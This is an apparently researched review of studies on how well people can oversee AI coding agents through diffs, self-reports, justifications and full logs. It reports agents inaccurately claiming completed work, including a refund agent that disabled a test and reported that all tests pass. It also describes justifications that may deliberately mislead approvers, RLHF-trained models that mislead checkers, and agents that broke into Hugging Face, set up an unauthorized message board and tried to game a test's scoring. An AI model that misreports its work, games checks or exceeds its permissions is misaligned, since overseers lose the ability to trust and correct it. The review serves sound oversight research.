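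On those 600, the score had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.55. About a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not badly inconsistent, and it missed 45% of the badly inconsistent ones. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%, would have badly inconsistent descriptions. But the 600 were not a simple random sample, and the estimate is very sensitive to small errors. If 2% of the 22,841 descriptions that passed were badly inconsistent, that would add another 457 cases.

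The score also doesn't measure whether a description is true. The refund agent switched off a test and reported that all payment tests pass. Its description would still score well on file types, because it mentions tests and a test file did change.

Gong and colleagues manually classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. The most common problem, in 45.4% of them, was that the description included changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% of the descriptions understated what had changed, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text.

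Some of these may be unfinished pull requests rather than false accounts of finished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of badly inconsistent descriptions (8.7%), and projects accepted only 3.4% of those pull requests, compared with 59.4% of Copilot's others. Across all five agents, projects accepted 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The researchers connect the lower acceptance rate to reviewers' trust, but a reviewer would also reject a pull request because the promised code isn't there.

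The 1.7% is compatible with the finding that self-reports leave out about nine-tenths of an agent's actions. The first study compares the description with the finished change, while the second compares the report with the process that led to the change. The refund agent's report, for example, omits at least 55 of the agent's 59 actions but correctly describes the repair in the diff. The 1.7% is also a share of pull requests, while the nine-tenths is a share of actions.

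### Are people's descriptions any better?

Developers also write incomplete descriptions. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared human pull requests with agent ones from the same collection Gong and colleagues used. They measured how similar the texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

Agents did slightly worse than humans at summarising a whole pull request. Their descriptions had a median similarity of 0.86 to the commit messages, compared with 0.88 for humans. But agents' individual commit messages matched the code slightly better than humans' did (0.72 compared with 0.68).

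These differences are small, and the comparison measures similarity, not accuracy. If an agent makes the same false claim in the description and the message, the two texts will still match closely. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the current generation of models. The comparison gives little reason to think that agents describe their diffs much worse than people do, but it doesn't cover how well either describes the work behind a diff.

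### Checking whether the statements are true

In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked an agent's statements against a much fuller set of evidence. The project was a 21,000-line tool for recovering data formats from Apple software. Claude wrote all the code and tests over several weeks, in response to 678 instructions from a user.

Leith split Claude's responses into separate statements and kept those in prominent places, such as closing paragraphs and summary tables. Two AI models from different companies then scored about 3,900 of them. They could read the code, the session transcripts and the project's documents, and scripts reran parts of the code to gather evidence. The two models gave similar results. The table shows the scores by Claude:

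| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| An explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% |
| A diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% |

A person also checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of statement. Agreement was much lower in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, but they checked whether the log contained an action to support a statement, while Leith checked whether the statement was true. For example, "All tests pass" can be true even if the agent never ran the tests.

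Even when 94% of individual statements are accurate, a response that contains several has a higher chance of including an error. Of the responses that Leith scored, 22% to 23% contained at least one. If a short report makes four claims, each with a 94.3% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, all four are right only 79% of the time, and when one is wrong, the approver doesn't know which.

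These results come from one unusual project and include answers given during the work as well as closing reports. They exclude statements the scorers couldn't reproduce, so they don't cover the claims that were hardest to check.

### A file that never existed

One of Leith's examples shows how a false account can misdirect a user. Claude had pointed the user to a file, and the user replied that it wasn't there. Claude then said the file was in its own working environment, not on the user's computer.

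This was plausible because agents often work in a separate environment. But twelve lines later in the transcript, Claude ran the same command from its own environment and got the same "file not found" error. It then suggested that something had wiped the file during a long wait, and completed the task another way.

Both explanations were wrong. Earlier in the session, a fault in one of Claude's tools had made every attempt to create the file fail without an error message, so the file had never existed on either computer.

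The agent's first false account was its reference to the file, which the user found to be false by looking. The explanation that followed was harder to check because the user couldn't see the agent's environment directly. The evidence was in the log, but finding it meant going back to the earlier attempts and seeing that they had produced nothing. An approver who asks an agent to explain a discrepancy may get a similar answer, one that fits the visible facts but that the agent hasn't tested.

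### False reports that developers noticed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied many more projects in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 after filtering out doubtful ones. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.6% of these episodes.

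In one of these episodes, a developer asked an agent to check a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent gave a more detailed report than before, saying that it had reviewed everything, run checks, and found all ten items complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed with an error because the database lacked a column that the code needed.

The 22.6% is a share of the problems developers complained about, not of all sessions or reports. It also leaves out every false report the developer believed, or noticed but didn't mention. These missing cases matter most for approval, because a false report does its damage when nobody challenges it. About 5,800 of the sessions come from the same public collection the first study used, so the two studies' evidence overlaps.

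Faulty code and inaccurate reports appeared in the same session about 20% more often than they would by chance. This makes sense if agents tend to report success whether or not the code works. It also means reports may be least reliable when the approver most needs them. Among episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%, and in 91% it did so only after the developer objected.

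Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved inaccurate reporting rose, but developers complained less often overall, so false reports may not have become more common. The rise was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked at code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Command-line agents had a higher share of reporting problems (26.7% compared with 20.4%) and made up more of the later sessions, which could explain some of the rise.

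### Newer models

AI companies test models for false reporting before releasing them. Anthropic's *System Card*, published on 1 September 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In its summary, Anthropic states that the model is less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover much more than false reports, so false reports could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all. OpenAI also warns that models sometimes recognise a test, which limits what such results show about ordinary use.

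Both companies are assessing their own products, but the improvement they report is plausible, and error rates from early 2026 sessions may overstate those of these models. Omissions are less likely to decline in the same way. A model that never makes a false claim still has to choose a few facts from a long trajectory, and if newer agents take on longer tasks, a report of the same length will cover a smaller share of the work.

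Anthropic also found that its new model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low. In these tests, the instructions came from the system prompt, the standing text a company writes to set up an agent for its users. The accuracy of an agent's reports can therefore depend on who configured it, and an approver at another company may never see the system prompt.

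## How does an agent-written justification affect the approver's judgement?

A justification is the agent's argument that its action is correct or safe to approve. Even if every sentence in it is true, it can lead the approver to the wrong decision. In the refund example, the agent asked permission at action 46 to set the discount to zero for 340 old orders in the staging database. Suppose the prompt had included this explanation:

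> These 340 orders have no discount recorded. They date from before the shop offered discounts, so the correct value is zero. This is a staging database, so the command won't affect any customer.

All three sentences are true, and the approver could confirm them in a few minutes. But the command also fills in the blanks that make the new code crash, so the trial that follows can't reveal the fault. An approver who checked every sentence would still not have checked what the command does.

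The agent's explanation addresses whether zero is the right discount, but the approver needed to know why the agent was changing data in order to test code. The agent cites the age of the orders and omits the crash that led to the command. It also justifies the command on the grounds that no customer would be affected, which is true of almost any command on a staging database. Someone who saw only the command might have wondered why a repair to the code needed different data. An approver who reads the explanation gets a good answer to a slightly different question and may not notice the difference.

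The same can happen outside software development. If an agent writes that a supplier's invoice matches the purchase order, the approver may compare the two documents without checking whether the bank account on the invoice is new.

### Four causes of a misleading justification

An agent could produce the explanation above for at least four reasons:

| Cause | How it could lead to this explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
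|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model treats the blank discounts as a fault in the staging copy alone | Earlier text in the log that makes the same mistake |
| Selective summary | The model identifies the crash correctly, but its short explanation leaves this out | A correct account of the crash in the log |
| Training that rewards approval | People who rated the model's answers preferred neat, confident ones, so it learned to write them | The same slant across many explanations, and less of it before that training |
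| Deliberate deception | The model works out that the command will hide the fault, and writes the explanation to stop the approver noticing | Text in the log that plans the concealment |

The wording could be identical in all four cases, so an approver can't identify the cause from the text alone, though the text may show that something is wrong, for example if two sentences contradict each other. The log can often distinguish an honest error from a selective summary, because it shows what the agent had found before it wrote the explanation. The effects of training are harder to distinguish from deception, since a deceptive model might not write its plan down.

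The causes can also overlap, as when a model aims to win approval and deceives people about that aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Researchers had deliberately trained it to exploit biases in the automated scoring of its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

Whether the agent made an honest error or was deceptive may not matter much for a single decision, because the approver should refuse the command either way. It matters more for what the company does next. Better access to the project's data might prevent an honest error, but it wouldn't stop a deceptive agent, which could save its worst actions for the cases approvers find hardest to judge.

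### Explanations make people accept wrong answers too

Researchers have run experiments on how explanations affect people who make decisions with an AI's advice. Most of these experiments involve answers to questions rather than an agent's actions, but the person's role is similar to an approver's.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommendation. For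 the logic questions, a researcher prepared a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones.

People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference to their accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall average.

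The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who didn't. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest participants learned to rely on the AI less. An approver who is familiar with the work may have the same advantage.

Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, and on the reviews they couldn't earn the bonus for high accuracy by copying the AI. Justifications may influence approvers more, since approvers seldom get such feedback.

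Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of an approver's work. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong. Without justifications, the approver catches six of the wrong actions and rejects 30 good ones. With justifications, the approver catches only three wrong actions but rejects just five good ones. The share of correct decisions rises from 96.6% to 98.8%, but the number of wrong actions approved also rises, from four to seven. The company might see fewer delays and conclude that the justifications had improved its review.

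### Training on what people approve

Many AI companies train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some kinds of mistake, the model can score well by making those mistakes convincingly.

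Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with a few simple tests. They then gave 35 people the passages and three minutes to check each answer, and gave 10 students ten minutes to check each program.

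RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. They also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
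| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result.

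But the question-answering experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the answer was correct.

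They repeated one of the two versions with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it hadn't improved in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human checks, so it isn't clear how convincing people would have found the new model's remaining mistakes.

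The programming result may be more reliable. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming effect. In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies also have to shorten texts in training, and that real checkers often lack the time to read long sources.

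The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It may be more informative about training on the approval of someone who can't see the evidence. The reward model judged arguments without the passage, and the arguments produced after this training also misled people who had the passage. A company would create similar conditions if it trained its agents on the decisions of approvers who read only the justification.

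Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity instead of its text. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that catches deliberate deception may therefore miss the effects of training on human approval.

### AI persuasion in debates and fundraising

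The models in these experiments were far less capable than today's. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well more recent models could persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI changed their ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

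In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with those who had a neutral chat, participants who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21p more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more.

The AI seems to have gained its advantage by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In earlier experiments summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), factual detail also mattered more than tailoring messages to the person.

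The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

Approving an action differs from these tasks in several ways that should protect the approver. A refund has a right amount, which the approver may be able to look up, whereas a policy debate may have no agreed answer. The researchers told the AI to persuade, but a company normally tells an agent to complete a task. An approver may also have to answer for a mistake, unlike a survey respondent who changes their mind about a policy. Most agent reports are also much shorter than these conversations. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median report made only four claims.

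The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Approvers are more vulnerable because an approval takes effect at once, and a later change of mind may not undo it. Limiting the length of justifications for important actions would be reasonable, although Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether this helps approvers.

### The case for justifications

Removing justifications altogether would also take away useful information, because a diff doesn't show what the change is for. In the delivery example, a description could add that the new zero is for orders customers collect in person. A reviewer could then ask whether any other orders lack a price, and would find the addresses the shop doesn't serve.

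*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) examines how descriptions relate to review in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. The data end in June 2019, before today's coding agents existed. In the paper's survey, 60% of developers rated descriptions as very or extremely important, partly because a description helps them understand a change and leaves a record for later.

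Most parts of a pull request description had little or no relationship with what happened in review. The main exception was a request for a particular kind of feedback, which appeared in 16% of pull requests. Those pull requests received more comments, took slightly longer to close, and had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of being merged. Reviewers may have engaged more because the author asked them to, but authors who ask may also be more cooperative in other ways.

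The higher merge rate doesn't show that review was better, because a description can make merging more likely either by helping a reviewer understand a good change or by reassuring them about a bad one. Faster merging is just as ambiguous. According to Pirouzkhah and colleagues, Google's guidelines state that a well-written summary makes faster acceptance more likely, but reviewers may also be faster because they read only the summary. To find out whether descriptions improve review, researchers would need to measure how many defects reviewers catch with and without them.

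A request for feedback directs the reviewer to a possible weakness, whereas a justification gives reasons to approve. Agents could write such requests too. For example, the delivery agent could have asked the reviewer to check its assumption that only collected orders lack a price. This would help only if the agent included the assumption that mattered, but it would take the reviewer little time to read.

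### Judging before reading the justification

An approver can also read the original request and the diff first, then write down a provisional decision and their main worry before opening the justification. If the justification changes their mind, they can identify which fact changed it and check that fact. This resembles the blind second reading of mammograms, which found more cancers.

Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. In the *To Trust or to Think* (2021) experiment, cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. It helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, so a company that lets its staff choose the most pleasant approval screen may end up with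 a less effective one.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer before trying the question themselves, and the researchers think this may have anchored the participants' judgement. The researchers cite work by Green and Chen in which asking people to answer first helped, though people and AI together still didn't outperform the better of the two working alone.

A more recent test with AI-written plans gave a confusing result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and finished draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look at the work, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if its most important step failed or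 changed, a third did both, and the rest continued without either exercise.

Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance, so neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful.

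Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but in their adjusted analysis, which accounts for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with that prompt as with no prompt. The two analyses also give opposite results on whether people judged faulty or fault-free work more accurately, so one of them may have the results coded backwards. Until someone resolves this, the study is poor evidence for either prompt. It also tested reflection only after people had seen the AI's work, so it doesn't show whether forming their own judgement first would help.

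If approvers must make a provisional decision before reading the agent's justification, those who see only one unfamiliar command may have to guess. For routine commands, approval fatigue would probably turn this step into a formality. It makes more sense for a few important actions, where the approver has the original request and enough time to study the change.

### Asking for the strongest reason against approval

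A company could also require every justification to include the best argument against the action. Bansal and colleagues tested something similar in one version of their experiment, where the AI explained only its preferred answer when it was confident, but also gave evidence for its second choice when it was unsure. People agreed less often with the recommendations it was unsure about, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to work out the right answer after rejecting the AI's.

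An approver's job is easier in this respect, because they can refuse a faulty change without knowing how to fix it. Refusing changes on doubt alone can prevent some harm, though it will also delay some good changes.

How much it helps to have the agent argue against its own action depends on why its justification would otherwise mislead. The counterargument could correct a selective summary by mentioning the crash that the agent left out. It would help less with an honest error, because an agent that has misunderstood the crash may not see the real objection. A deceptive agent could offer a weak objection that the approver can easily dismiss.

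The approver could write the objection instead, before reading the agent's argument. This takes longer and requires some knowledge of the work, but not always the full history. In the delivery example, an experienced reviewer could object from the diff alone that other code might rely on the old `None`.

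## Can a reviewer reconstruct what happened from the full record?

If diffs, self-reports and justifications all leave out information an approver needs, a company could show the approver the full log instead. In the refund example, the 2,500-line log contains enough evidence to refuse the change, but no single line shows that refunds on old orders will crash once the shop deploys the code. The approver has to connect the disabled test with the altered staging data and realise that both hide the same fault.

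Researchers can test whether people manage this kind of thing by giving them an agent's record and asking whether its result is right.

### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its screen shows the plan, each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

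In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer.

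The other tasks went better, with five wrong results in ten attempts at collecting recipes and one in nine at ordering a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Even with a complete record, a reviewer who reads the agent's text and skips the screenshot beside it can be misled.

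These results are for a person and an agent working together, so they include cases where the person saw the fault but couldn't get the agent to fix it. The right answer also wasn't always clear. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this wanted three different calculations. But many participants found the record long and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

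For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements for the answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met. Below these it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants saw a finished task with one of these summaries and could open the full record at any time.

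| Summary | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The gap between 39% and 65% is a difference of only six trials (9 of 23 versus 15 of 23). Each summary also had its own three tasks, only two of which had a wrong answer, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the gap. People took longer and opened the full record more often when they had the checklist, which may have helped them as much as the checklist itself.

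### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A flowchart of the aquarium task might have boxes for finding the price of the passes, finding the ticket prices, multiplying by four visits and subtracting. This is the right method, but the boxes would look the same whether the agent had found the child's price or guessed it. A reasonable process is good evidence that the method was sound, but it gives a reviewer very little evidence about whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

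Supporting evidence could reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed evidence for every criterion they could think of, though the criterion that mattered was missing.

Participants also used the agent's process to find real errors, for example by noticing that it had skipped a check, so hiding the process wouldn't solve the problem. Some participants felt lost with the checklist because it didn't show how the agent had got from one step to the next.

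### A better display that raised false confidence

The third study combined the checklist with the full record, so clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a display much like the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

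| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

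Hedges' g measures the size of an effect as the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new display. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.34 points, so the difference is 0.88 standard deviations, and a correction for small samples reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

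The new display therefore made people moderately faster at recognising wrong answers but hardly more accurate. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original display.

The confidence scores are more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were much less confident when it was wrong than when it was right, so a company could have asked approvers how sure they were and sent the doubtful cases to someone else. With the new display, people were about equally confident either way, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers.

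Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. In the refund example, "all payment tests pass" would have had a green tick beside it. Participants who relied on the ticks were relying on the agent's account of its own work, which the ticks made look as if someone had checked it.

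With so few participants, these results are uncertain. Only one of the four intervals in the table excludes zero, and it barely does. Many participants also looked up the answers themselves, which may have made the two displays seem more alike than they would in ordinary use. For example, someone approving a database command usually can't redo the agent's work to check the result.

### What developers do with the record

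Outside a study, people may never open the record. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and two colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them from the same company. These developers seldom watched an agent work, and when they reviewed its results they relied on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan. One developer said they looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. Assuming the plan was followed is risky because agents often skip planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

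Many of the developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or spot-checked it by skimming file names, function names and summaries. One compared each reason the agent gave with the work that followed. This check would catch an agent that had strayed from its task, but it would miss the refund agent, which said it would set the old discounts to zero and then did so.

When the work was unfamiliar, some developers trusted the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". A fuller record wouldn't have helped this developer much, because they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

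Another developer instead read and approved every line, since colleagues would rely on them to know what the code did. This takes a lot of work, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so the reviewer has to reread everything after each correction. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may often be enough.

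In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers work with an agent, rather than relying on what engineers say they do in interviews. The engineers used the agent to write a short script that copied data between Excel files. They paid most attention at the start, when three of them checked the files in the folder and read the agent's plan closely. While the agent worked, two of the four looked away from the screen. When faced with the output, one said "I'm not reading all of that," which became the paper's title.

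Afterwards, none of the four people could correctly say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Four people doing one small task can't show how common this is, and remembering the number of functions is a poor measure of how well someone checked a script. The script was meant to produce an Excel file, so it made sense to look at that file first, but this kind of check finds only the faults that show up in that one file.

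Delegating the work doesn't seem to leave people with more attention for checking it. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and Qiao (2026) recorded the brain activity of 11 people over 22 sessions. When participants worked with an agent, they were indifferent to how the task turned out, even on their own projects, and their mental load was higher than with an AI that didn't act on its own. The study was exploratory, and brain recordings measure interest only indirectly.

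There is also evidence that some people stay involved. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments that look wrong. If so, they could miss serious faults that look normal at the time, such as the command in the refund example, which looked like routine tidying.

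### Do careful readers agree about what went wrong?

People who read an entire record carefully might still disagree about which action caused a failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read each of 486 failed runs and marked the critical error, meaning the earliest step where a correct action could have turned the failure into a success.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that works for more than two people:

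kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If reviewers sort actions into "risky" and "safe" and would agree half the time by guessing, 76% agreement gives a kappa of (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. This means their agreement is only about halfway between what guessing would produce and perfect agreement.

In 400 runs of tasks such as customer service, averaging 29 steps, agreement between annotators was almost perfect (kappa 0.91). In 86 coding runs, averaging 120 steps, kappa was 0.67. Annotators choosing one step out of more than a hundred should rarely agree by chance, so 0.67 probably means that any two chose the same step about two-thirds of the time. In about 8% of the coding runs, all three annotators chose different steps. The coding runs were both longer and more technical, so it isn't clear which difference made agreement harder.

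These annotators knew that every run had failed, whereas an approver has to decide whether anything is wrong. People agree less on that kind of judgement. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 among reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, since competent people can accept different levels of risk. But it means that a company's decision to stop an action may depend on who is on duty.

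A long record also contains many mistakes that don't matter. Qi and colleagues found 381 mistakes in a sample of 50 failed runs, or between seven and eight per run, but only one per run was critical. Agents later repaired 62% of the others. A reviewer who finds a mistake in such a log has therefore most likely found one that was harmless or that the agent later fixed, and has to keep reading to find out.

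The critical mistake may also occur long before the visible failure. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the typical gap between it and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In a 120-step run, a reviewer would have to go back about 80 steps from the failure to find the mistake. They excluded seven records of more than 200,000 characters each because, in their view, neither a person nor a model can read that much in one pass. Their results therefore omit the longest records, where a reviewer would presumably need the most help.

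A simple text search showed that in 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter had stopped the agent that was coordinating the others. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had already reviewed these runs to identify the agent responsible for each failure, and in most cases they had named an agent other than the coordinator. They may have been right about the original mistake, but their labels didn't record that the final answer came from the software.

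### Three investigators and 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

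Few outside reviewers have had as much material as the investigators, who drew on the agents' trajectories, the reasoning text the agents had written, and a message board the agents had set up without permission. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Three people who each work ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours between them. If they spent all of it reading 70,000 messages and files, they would have about nine seconds for each. If they skipped the board and read only the trajectories, they would have nine minutes per agent.

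The team instead relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go through the material. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators considered models unreliable at this kind of work but thought a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

The investigators also drew conclusions from samples. One agent had become a coordinator, and they estimated that it issued about 10% of all the assignments posted while it was active. In a sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received work that originated with it. If the sample was random, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. A sample of 30 is large enough to show that the coordinator mattered, but too small to find rare behaviour reliably. If 12 of the 1,200 agents had done something dangerous that the others had not, a random sample of 30 would have missed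 all 12 about 74% of the time.

Even so, the record changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The later investigation found that they had been trying to trick the test's automatic scoring system, and that the break-in became part of their research into how to do so. A reviewer with only the agents' final answers could hardly have worked this out.

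The full record didn't give the investigators a fully independent view, because they needed a model to read most of it, and the one they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no cases of it lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks this probably won't hold for future models.

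The team also had the advantage of knowing that something serious had happened, roughly when, and which agents were involved. Someone approving an ordinary action has a few minutes and no such lead.

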